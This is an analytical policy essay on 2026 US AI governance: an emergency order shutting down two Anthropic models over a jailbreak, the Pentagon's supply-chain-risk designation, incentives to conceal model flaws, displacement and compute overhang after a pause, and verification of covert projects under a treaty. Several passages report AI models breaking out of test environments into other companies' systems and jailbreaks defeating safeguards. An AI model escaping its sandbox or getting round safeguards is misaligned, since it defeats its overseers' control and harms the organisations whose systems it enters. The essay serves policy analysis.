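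The precedent may matter more than the 18 days. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process in Trump's June order. This usefully gives developers a strong reason to let the government test their models early, but it also makes the voluntary process compulsory in practice, without a statute that defines what a model must pass. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases, because no known safeguard resists every jailbreak. That is true if any bypass is enough for a shutdown, but developers can't tell whether it is.

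On the public evidence, the order probably did more harm than good. Good evidence of Chinese access to Mythos 5 could reverse that judgement, because Mythos 5 is the less restricted version. But screening requests to Fable 5 with a classifier would have been an odd way to address access to Mythos 5.

### The "supply chain risk" designation

Anthropic was already in court against the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The company held a $200 million Pentagon contract and had been the first frontier developer to put models on classified networks. The department demanded permission for "all lawful use", but Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

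On 27 February Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would cut Anthropic off, and a formal determination followed on 3 March. They designated the company a supply chain risk to national security, told every federal agency to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from any business with it, even business unrelated to the military, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Days earlier, Hegseth had called Claude "exquisite" technology at a meeting with the company, according to Anthropic's lawsuit, as quoted by Gulf Times.

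The default was for the department to end the contract and buy from another company, as any dissatisfied customer can. The designation went further by pushing other companies to drop Claude.

The department had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions in March. On 27 August she set aside the designation under the first statute, remarking that "the record is slim". That statute covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she held that enforcing contract terms in good faith is neither sabotage nor subversion. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that she also found the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism.

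The federal appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the second statute. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation, two to one. The second statute covers any person who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority attributed the ban to the contract dispute and saw no link to Anthropic's public statements. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that the government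 could now designate any contractor that enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

According to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. While it is pending, contractors may not use Claude in their work for the department.

The military has a fair reason not to depend on software whose maker might block a function in wartime. But the designation also gives developers who want defence contracts a stronger reason to leave safety restrictions out of their models.

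Accounts differ on whether the quarrel influenced the June order. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks wrote that anyone who connected the two was wrong. But an administration official complained to Axios that some colleagues had argued for giving Anthropic another chance and that "they screwed us". Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, describes the order as a "standardless export letter" based on disputed technical facts and personality conflicts. None of this proves retaliation, but without a published standard, outsiders can't check whether a company on better terms with the White House would have been given a week to fix the same flaw.

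### Why developers might stop reporting dangers

Penalties without published standards can reduce safety in four steps:

1. Officials hold a severe power, such as shutting down a model, and do not say when they will use it. A developer can't predict which finding will trigger it.
2. Officials can then be lenient with companies they like and harsh with critics. Outsiders have no rule against which to compare their decisions.
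3. Developers learn that good relations with officials protect them at least as well as good safeguards do, and divide their effort accordingly.
4. A developer that reports a dangerous capability in its own model gives officials grounds for a penalty. It may therefore look less hard for such capabilities, let fewer outsiders test the model, or keep quiet about what it finds.

A simple comparison shows when keeping quiet pays. Suppose a developer finds a flaw and can fix it at the same cost whether or not it tells the government. If it reports the flaw, officials shut the model down with probability *q*, at a cost of *L* to the company. If it stays silent, the flaw comes out anyway with probability *d*. Officials then shut the model down and also impose a penalty *P* for concealment. Silence is cheaper if

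*qL* > *d*(*L* + *P*).

In the table, the flaw has a 20% chance of becoming known. Except where noted, a shutdown lasts 18 days and costs $200 million, and the penalty for concealment is $1 million, the most that California's SB 53 allows per violation. The other figures are invented.

| Situation | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of a shutdown after a report | $100 million | $40.2 million |
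| 10% chance of a shutdown after a report | $20 million | $40.2 million |
| 50% chance, but shutdowns last at most three days | $16.7 million | $6.9 million |
| 50% chance, with a $400 million penalty for concealment | $100 million | $120 million |

If the penalty for not reporting is $1 million, a company loses less by staying silent once the chance that a report leads to a shutdown exceeds about 20%. A company that officials favour might face a 10% chance and report, while one they dislike might face a 50% chance and stay silent, so the government would get fewer reports from the companies it trusts least.

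Publishing a standard solves only part of the problem. Suppose the standard rules out shutdowns for minor flaws and requires them for severe ones. Developers can then report minor flaws safely, but they are certain to lose $200 million if they report a severe one. The penalty for concealment would have to exceed $800 million before reporting cost less than concealment. A standard therefore works best together with shorter shutdowns or a higher chance of detection.

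The comparison leaves out several reasons to report. A hidden flaw could lead to an attack, after which the company could face lawsuits and lose customers. Many employees would know about the flaw, and any of them might talk. Some companies also report dangers because they think it is the right thing to do.

There is no public evidence that a developer has hidden a dangerous capability since the June order. Anthropic promised to tell the government about serious jailbreaks and invited outside researchers to submit any they found in Fable 5. Later in the summer it reported that its own models had broken into systems from test environments. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in is weaker evidence of openness, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack. But successful concealment leaves no public record, so these disclosures can't rule it out.

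Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic, brought the June danger to light and would not discuss its talks with the government. A company that reports a flaw in another developer's model does not risk a shutdown of its own, and a rival could profit if the other model is shut down. Developers may therefore become more careful about who they let test their models, even though outside testers often find flaws that a company's own staff missed.

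### Which safeguards would help

Written reasons are the easiest safeguard to provide. Officials could give the company a confidential explanation with the order and publish a summary once the flaw is fixed. They would need a standard to refer to, and Anthropic's proposed scale for jailbreaks is a possible start. It rates how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first measure. But Anthropic would itself be judged by the scale, so CAISI should write or at least revise the government's version. Written reasons also don't prevent misuse on their own. The Defense Department made formal written findings under the second statute, and the dissenting judge still thought the department had gone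 too far.

A time limit would make an emergency order lapse after, say, 14 days unless officials renewed it with fresh reasons. Lutnick's order lasted only slightly longer than that, so a 14-day limit would have changed little in June except to make officials explain why they were renewing it. A three-day limit would do more. In the earlier example, where officials act on half of all reports, the penalty for concealment would need to be $50 million instead of $300 million for reporting to pay. But some flaws take weeks to fix, and officials who must renew an order every few days may do so without much thought.

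Court review is valuable but slow. Legion filed its lawsuit 11 days after the June order, and Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, before any reported ruling. Judge Lin took 23 days to block the first designation and nearly six months to reach a final decision. Companies may also prefer not to sue. Anthropic negotiated over the June order and left the lawsuit to a customer, perhaps because it was preparing to go public and, as Bove suggests, open hostility with the administration could have interfered.

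Courts also need a clear rule to apply. The two supply chain cases had different outcomes largely because one statute requires an adversary and the other does not. A law that let officials act against any "unacceptable risk" would leave judges little to enforce. Drafters of emergency powers such as those in the FRONTIER Act can avoid this problem by defining the danger and requiring officials to consider milder measures first.

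Protecting those who report flaws would address the fourth step. A developer that promptly reports a flaw in its own model could get a short period to fix it before officials may order a shutdown, unless people are in immediate danger. Employees and outside researchers would need protection from dismissal and lawsuits. The Super Intelligence Force is building a channel for early warnings, but developers will have little reason to use it until the Force publishes how it will treat companies that do.

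## Development that moves abroad or speeds up after a pause

Commerce Secretary Lutnick's order of June 2026 shut down two of Anthropic's models, but it could not have stopped a developer in Hangzhou. Every national rule has this limit. If a rule makes frontier work slow, costly or illegal in one country, researchers, capital or technical leadership may move to countries with weaker safeguards. This shift is called displacement.

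A pause on training can do harm even if no developer moves abroad. Chips and methods keep improving during the pause, but developers are not allowed to use them for large training runs. This unused capacity is called an overhang. When the pause ends, developers can use all of it at once, and capabilities may jump.

### When displacement makes things worse

Moving frontier AI development abroad leaves the world less safe than the default only if foreign rivals are close enough to take over, can get the staff and chips they need, and are less careful than the developers they replace.

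The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. It accepts that a halt by the leading country alone would most likely not be enough, because the country in second place would catch up and carry on. If the leader halts for 12 months and a rival 8 months behind keeps its pace, the rival will be 4 months ahead when the halt ends. The rival may slow down once it catches up, though, because it can no longer copy methods that the leader has already shown to work.

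Chinese developers are closer to their American rivals in model performance than in revenue or computing capacity. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on DeepSeek's own mathematics and coding tests. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 only four months earlier. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. It also estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If American development halted, Chinese developers could probably catch up within a year or so, but they would find it much harder to advance further.

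There is hardly any evidence on whether staff would move abroad, and nobody seems to have measured how many researchers leave a country because of its AI rules. The MIRI team argues, plausibly, that few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful of departures could help another country a great deal. Lutnick's order may have given some of Anthropic's foreign staff a reason to leave.

Companies can also move their computing abroad without moving their people. Chinese developers have done this by renting chips in other countries, a loophole that the Commerce Department's November rule targets. A developer trying to escape an American law could do the same, but it would struggle to find enough chips. By Epoch AI's count, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States.

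Developers abroad are not necessarily less careful than American ones. Since August 2023, China has required many public chatbot services to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch, a stricter rule than any in American federal law. However, the assessment deals largely with banned content, including political content, and gives much less protection against an unreleased model that breaks out of a test. The break-ins of 2026 that companies have disclosed came from American laboratories, so development in the default case isn't especially careful either.

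Work can also move between developers in the same country. The essay *We’re not ready* warns that a badly designed rule can amount to an honour system, in which people who worry about the risks leave AI development while less worried people race ahead. Export controls do not prevent this, because it can happen without a foreign rival.

One remedy is to regulate developers according to where they sell instead of where they are based. The EU's AI Act covers any developer that offers a model on the European market, so a company that moves to Singapore must still comply unless it gives up its European customers. But a rule based on sales does not cover a model that a company uses only internally, such as the unreleased OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

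### How much computing power China has

The best-measured case is the American restriction, since October 2022, on sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* explains that the real target is advanced AI, which needs enormous computing power. The controls show how well a country can replace technology that another country refuses to sell it, and whether China has the chips to take over AI development that moves there. They don't show whether American companies would leave, because they hold back a rival instead of domestic developers.

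Analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents, named after a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* covers chip ownership, while ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates all the computing power that Chinese developers can use.

| Source | China's computing power | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ownership | Just over 5% of the world's at the end of 2025 | Chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled ones |
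| Epoch AI, customs records | About 10% since 2022 | Chips that ended up in China, including Chinese-made ones |
| ChinaTalk | 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or about 14% of the world's | Also smuggled chips and computing rented abroad |

ChinaTalk's range is 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A companion ChinaTalk article estimated how much computing China's AI companies need and reached almost the same total, though its author admits that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

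Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, but the true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records also suggest smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

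Chinese factories account for a smaller share of AI computing power than of AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output would equal 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia's would equal 23 million. Huawei would therefore supply less than 4% of the two companies' combined computing power.

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processor with data fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory instead and that another third use foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in by the end of 2025. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that Chinese factories could make tens of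 millions of processors a year if they made nothing else on their advanced lines, but those processors would be of limited use without fast memory.

### Have the controls delayed China or stimulated it?

Supporters of the controls point to the gap in output between Huawei and Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that Huawei's computing output will fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even under assumptions it describes as very generous to Huawei. There are other signs of a shortage. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, Huawei recently raised the price of one leading chip by 60%, and Chinese developers still train their models largely on Nvidia hardware.

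Critics say the controls gave Huawei a market it could not have won by itself. Nvidia supplied about 90% of China's AI computing before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reports that Huawei's Eric Xu now claims his company outsells Nvidia there. Xu concedes that Chinese chips are less powerful but says buyers can be sure of getting them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) puts Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for 2026 at $12 billion, up from $7.5 billion in 2025.

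The Chinese government contributed to this shift. In 2025 the US government blocked even the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, and in response Chinese officials urged companies to switch to local suppliers. The switch was under way by the time the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell the stronger H200. Sales of the H200 to China have since made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Some of the stimulus may be permanent, because removing the controls would not restore Chinese buyers' trust.

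A shortage of chips may also have encouraged more efficient methods. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took 2.8 million chip-hours, about a tenth of what Meta reported for its largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek used a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export controls. But methods were improving quickly everywhere, and DeepSeek published many of its own, so American developers could use them too.

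The two readings are compatible, because a company can win most of a market that has shrunk. Chinese buyers could have matched Huawei's entire 2026 output by buying about 4% of Nvidia's. China once provided up to a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Without the controls, China would almost certainly have more computing power today than it does now, even counting the smuggled and rented chips it uses.

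The controls also spur Chinese chipmaking, but the harm from that comes later. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits to make up for its less advanced factories, but Epoch AI doesn't expect the first AI chip built this way until 2030. If the most dangerous period in AI development comes before then, the controls will slow China when delay matters most. If it comes in the late 2030s, they may have helped to create a second supply chain outside American control. The evidence so far suggests that the controls have delayed China more than they have helped it, but four years of data can't show whether that will still be true in the late 2030s.

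A domestic halt would make export controls harder to maintain. American developers would need fewer new chips, so Nvidia would seek other customers and lobby for permission to sell to them. The MIRI team therefore combines its proposed halt with controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. Its proposal would also forbid people from member countries from assisting banned research anywhere, and would pay former AI developers to do safer work. Member countries would get access to shared computing clusters, and only they could sell AI services to other members. This agreement would probably work better than a national halt, but only if both the United States and China took part.

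### What builds up during a halt

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 of the large chip clusters that developers use for training. Between 2019 and 2025, the performance of the leading clusters grew 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year.

If methods also improve threefold a year, effective computation, which counts better methods as if they were extra chips, grows 7.5-fold a year (2.5 × 3). If a government stops large training runs for one year and nothing else changes, developers can use up to 7.5 times as much effective computation when the halt ends as when it began. With Ho and colleagues' central estimate, a sixfold yearly gain from methods, the figure would be 15.

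Without the halt, developers would have made the same 7.5-fold gain in several steps over the year, rather than in the few months a large training run takes.

The jump shrinks if investment, chip production or research slows as well. Let *g* be the growth in effective computation during the halt. If developers use the backlog at once and then grow at the normal rate again, later models arrive behind schedule by

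12 × ln(7.5/*g*) / ln 7.5 months.

| During a one-year halt | Growth in effective computation (*g*) | Delay to later models |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters and methods improve as usual | 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 | None |
| Developers install faster chips but no additional ones | 1.6 × 3 = 4.8 | 3 months |
| Nobody expands or upgrades clusters | 1 × 3 = 3 | 5 months |
| Nobody expands or upgrades clusters, and methods improve at half speed | 1 × 1.7 = 1.7 | 9 months |

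The longer a halt delays AI development, the smaller the jump when development resumes. People who warn of a huge jump after a halt cannot also dismiss the halt on the grounds that rivals and markets would have abandoned AI in the meantime.

Which row is realistic depends mostly on what the halt covers. The essay *Against argument from overhang risk* argues that a halt would reduce demand for everything developers need, so companies would invest less in chips, factories and research. One reader replied that Nvidia would still have customers who play video games or run existing AI models. Another reader thought that a rule against only the largest training runs would leave about 90% of the overhang in place. The replies seem right about a short halt, because chipmakers plan years ahead and businesses would still need chips to run the models they already use. Over five or ten years, investors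 would have time to move their money elsewhere.

Methods would probably improve more slowly during a pause, because developers discover some of them only by training large models. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* adds that a very large run goes better if the developer has recently completed one a tenth of the size. However, a reader of the LessWrong version suggested that limits on computation would lead researchers to pursue efficiency gains they now neglect. Some of those gains would carry over to larger models once the limits were lifted.

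Some estimates of the jump are too high. One reader of *Against argument from overhang risk* calculated that a three-year pause would allow a 32,000-fold increase. The calculation assumes that chips become four times as good every year, but Pilz and colleagues found that this takes about three years. Growth of 7.5-fold a year would produce an increase of about 420-fold over three years, still a very large jump.

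OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 was too short to test the theory. Even if it had covered all of the company's training, it would have created an overhang of about 8% at this rate.

### Looking for an overhang in history

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searches several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which an outside event stopped a technology, its main input kept improving, and progress then caught up with the old trend.

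The closest match was the land speed record. The war stopped progress in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years but did not quite reach the earlier trend. Few people spent much money on the record, though, and somebody might have tried a jet engine sooner if more had been at stake. A reader suggested American warships between the world wars as another partial case.

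The survey gives several reasons why catching up is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. American scientists, for example, stopped some genetic experiments in 1974 and resumed them the next year under strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors and students, who may not return quickly.

The survey is useful evidence against treating a jump after a pause as the normal outcome, but AI may be an exception. One reader objected that most technologies advance mainly through research on the technology itself, which stops during a ban. AI depends unusually heavily on chips, which would keep improving for other customers. Few of the technologies in the survey had both a clean pause and an input that improved independently, so it could not have found many jumps.

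### Belrose's case against a pause

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose combined the displacement and overhang arguments. She expected a realistic pause to cover some Western countries and leave chip development unrestricted. Careless researchers would work for laboratories abroad, perhaps remotely, and governments outside the pause would try to overtake those inside it. Meanwhile, chip performance per dollar would double every 2.5 years, a 16-fold increase over ten years. As other countries caught up, political pressure would force the pause to end abruptly, and AI capabilities would jump.

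She also argued that a pause would hurt safety research. Researchers learn by testing ideas on real models and correcting what goes wrong, and a pause would have limited them to models no stronger than GPT-4. In her view, the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 were effectively a pause for safety research, because researchers had nothing like a general AI system to study, and most theories from that period have proved useless or misleading.

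Her argument about feedback is weaker now than it was in 2023. Unlike GPT-4, today's models can work independently for hours and break into another company's network, and their developers do not fully control them, so a pause now would leave safety researchers with a great deal to study. Her argument about partial pauses has held up better. The 2026 evidence on chips suggests China would need longer than she feared to overtake a paused United States, but it gives no reason to think China would wait.

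In the comments under *AI pause will likely backfire*, another participant in the debate described a national pause as a stopgap until governments agreed on stronger international rules. Belrose answered that nobody could assume they would agree. She opposed even a worldwide pause, because she thought the institutions needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny. That objection would apply even if no overhang built up.

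### Arriving later after a jump

*Against argument from overhang risk* points out that a pause delays any dangerous system that would otherwise have arrived before the pause ended. That delay remains even if development fully catches up afterwards. For a system that would have arrived later, the outcome depends on how much progress slowed during the pause and how researchers used the time.

Suppose developers would build a dangerous system in 18 months by default. With a one-year halt during which only methods improve, as in the third row of the table, they build it after about 23 months. Safety researchers gain 5 months in total, but they have only 11 months to work with models stronger than today's, instead of 18.

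If a month of research on those stronger models is worth *v* months of research on today's, the default provides the equivalent of 18*v* months of safety research on today's models, and the halt provides about 12 + 11.4*v*. The halt is better if *v* is below about 1.8. If clusters and methods improve as usual during the halt, the system arrives after 18 months either way, and the halt is better only if *v* is below 1. If the system was only 6 months away, the halt is better for any *v* below 2, even if development catches up completely.

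People who expect most useful safety research to happen on the last few models before a dangerous one would choose a high *v* and oppose the halt. Nobody has measured *v*, and it probably differs between kinds of work. Securing test environments doesn't require a stronger model, but learning how a more capable model might deceive its testers probably does. A jump also leaves everyone else less time to adapt. Narayanan, a computer scientist, objects on these grounds to nonproliferation, the policy of restricting who can obtain powerful AI, arguing that it makes shocks much more sudden when they come.

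Governments can soften the jump by lifting a halt gradually. Suppose that after a one-year halt the regulator lets the limit on training computation double every six months, while clusters keep growing 2.5-fold a year. Developers then need about two years to use up the backlog of hardware. The threefold gain from better methods still arrives at once, because a limit on computation doesn't restrict how efficiently developers use it.

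A gradual schedule for lifting a limit helps only if it stays in force. *Cruxes for overhang* lists several ways a limit could end suddenly, such as an expiry date, a court ruling or alarm about a foreign rival's progress. Legislators can avoid the first by writing the schedule into the original law. They have much less control over the other two.

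## Secret projects under a ban or treaty

A worldwide ban on dangerous AI training would leave developers no country to move to, but some might continue in secret. *Against an AI Research Moratorium* predicts that a moratorium would lead to "a covert arms race" among the most secretive and paranoid groups, because everyone who complied would lose power to those who only pretended to comply.

### When cheating makes a ban worse

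For cheating to make a ban worse than open development, a covert project must reach a dangerous capability before anyone finds and stops it. It must also be less safe than the open work that the ban replaced. Let *a* be the probability that somebody starts a covert project, *s* the probability that it succeeds before discovery, and *h* the probability that its success ends in catastrophe. Let *d* be the probability that open development would have caused a catastrophe over the same years. Counting only the harm from cheating, the ban is worse if

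*a* × *s* × *h* > *d*.

Since *a* and *s* can't exceed 1, *h* has to be larger than *d* for the ban to be worse. Suppose open development carries a 10% risk, there is a 50% chance that somebody cheats, and a cheat has a 30% chance of succeeding. The ban is then worse only if a successful covert project has more than about a 67% chance of ending in catastrophe. If open development carries a risk of only 2%, that threshold falls to about 13%. People who think the default is fairly safe therefore have more reason to fear cheating than people who think it is very dangerous.

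A secret project counts against the ban only if the ban caused it. A classified AI programme that a government would have run anyway adds nothing to *a*, though a treaty might make it more secretive.

Suspicion of cheating can also do harm, because a false rumour could restart the race as easily as a real secret project could. The Technical Governance Team at MIRI, which proposed the halt discussed in the previous section, admits that world leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

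### What each kind of verification can show

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to check whether a country is keeping to a limit on AI, grouped by how much help the suspected country has to give. Satellite images, power data, customs records, financial records and whistleblowers require little or no help. Inspections need the country's permission, and chips that report their own location or use need the cooperation of manufacturers.

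Satellites are good at finding large data centres, mainly because of their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a classifier that found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100 chips need, but missed all four smaller ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats such images as one complementary layer of verification. A photograph of a data centre can't show whether its chips are training a banned model or answering customers' questions.

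Power data has a similar limit. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work for new chips, and if it does, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty starts. But millions of chips have already been sold without this tracking.

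Inspectors at a declared site can count chips, check them against an inventory and examine records of training runs. Checking what the chips have computed is much harder. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, sorts possible agreements by whether governments could verify them.

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
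|---|---|---|
| Pool AI resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A training ban belongs in the third row. One scheme in the report would install special monitoring hardware in data centres and build a jointly trusted facility where each side could check the other's records without learning its secrets. Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train large models across many small data centres and that methods improve quickly. Their "yes" is therefore fairly robust for known data centres, but nobody has built the system yet.

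People who know about a secret project can reveal what technical monitoring misses. Wasil and colleagues cite three whistleblowers who exposed the bank Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds, which led to a $415 million settlement in 2016 and $83 million in rewards. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say whistleblower programmes and interviews are nearly ready to use. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about a project and how loyal those people are. An engineer in an authoritarian state risks much more than a bank employee in New York, so whistleblowing is less likely to work there than the Merrill Lynch case suggests.

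All of these methods also raise false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts worldwide. Suppose a monitoring system flags 90% of hidden AI sites and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. With one hidden site among 20,000 data centres, it would probably flag that site along with about 200 innocent ones. The New START nuclear treaty allowed 18 on-site inspections a year, and at that rate inspectors would need about 11 years to visit every flagged site. Combining several kinds of evidence would shorten the list, but an AI treaty would still need many more inspections than New START.

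### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed proposal for a ban is in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition with these rules:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring.
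- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.
- Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies locate existing chips, and inspectors follow new ones from the factory.
- Governments ban research that would make general AI more capable or verification less reliable.
- Members respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions first, and may go on to disrupt a project by other means.

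The draft's training limit is low enough to forbid anyone from training another model like DeepSeek's R1, which used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, though people could keep using existing models. A covert project that crossed the limit would be dangerous only if it went well beyond the models that companies had already released.

The limit of 16 chips makes sense on this scale. If an H100 performs about 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, 16 of them would take four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, while 10,000 would take just over two days. In a year, 10,000 could perform 1.6 × 10^26 operations, more than California's threshold for a frontier model. Satellites can therefore miss data centres far larger than the draft can tolerate, and inspectors would have to find almost every chip by other means.

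Estimates of how many chips inspectors would miss vary widely. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think inspectors could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million chips, or 5% of the total, untraced. They can't rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its operators actively conceal it, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. These figures come from public sources, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better.

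The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, is more optimistic. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), which imagines a US–Chinese agreement in the late 2020s, the group expects governments to locate 98.5% of chips and thinks a project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox likewise estimate that about 99% of relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. But Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not on their share of the total. Today 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips, and that number would rise as the total stock grew. A comment on *additional research for plan a* gives the group's median estimate for a secret project as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for detection.

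The decade also depends on how fast methods improve. If they become three times more efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in about four. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to fail before chip tracking does. The draft bans research as well as training for this reason.

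A research ban is the least tested part of the draft. Unlike chips, which come from a few factories, research ideas can come from anyone with the right training. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have that training, and would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to find out what they are working on. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, some of them aimed at covert projects. The ban would not have to stop research completely. If it slowed the yearly fall in the number of chips needed from threefold to 1.5-fold, the drop from 100,000 chips to 10,000 would take nearly six years instead of two.

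Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They also list covert state-backed projects among the ways it could fail, and say it is hard to predict how well the safeguards would work. These views are compatible because large secret state facilities probably didn't exist when they wrote the draft, but governments have more time to build them with each year that passes without an agreement.

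### The arithmetic of detection

Individual detection methods don't have to be very good if several work independently. Suppose each of five methods has a 20% chance of finding a covert project in a given year. The chance that all five miss it is 0.8^5, or 33%, so inspectors have a 67% chance of finding it within a year. Over two years, the chance of finding it rises to 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%.

These figures assume that the methods fail independently. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification as "largely independent", but three of them (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work) depend partly on people who know about the project. If very few people know, all three become weaker. The table shows what happens when one act of concealment defeats several methods.

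| Methods that still work | Found within one year | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 67% | 89% | 99.6% |
| Three | 49% | 74% | 96% |
| Two | 36% | 59% | 89% |
| One | 20% | 36% | 67% |
| Five or none, with equal probability | 34% | 45% | 50% |

The last row is the most worrying. If there is a 50% chance that concealment defeats every method, inspectors never have more than a 50% chance of finding the project, however long they look. A sixth method of the same kind would hardly help, but even a weaker one would help much more if it failed for different reasons. Chip records from the factory and testimony from employees work well together for this reason.

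The 20% is invented, and nobody knows the real figure for AI. How long a project takes matters at least as much as the yearly chance of detection. If a covert project takes ten years, as Plan A suggests, a single method with a 20% yearly chance of detection has an 89% chance of finding it. If the project takes six months, all five methods together have only a 43% chance.

### Whether a secret project would be less safe

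Outsiders often notice problems that developers miss, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. A covert project can't publish reports of its incidents or invite independent testers, and it can consult few experts. The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* makes this argument about secret development in general, and predicts that secret projects will settle high-stakes disputes with more speculation and fewer calculations.

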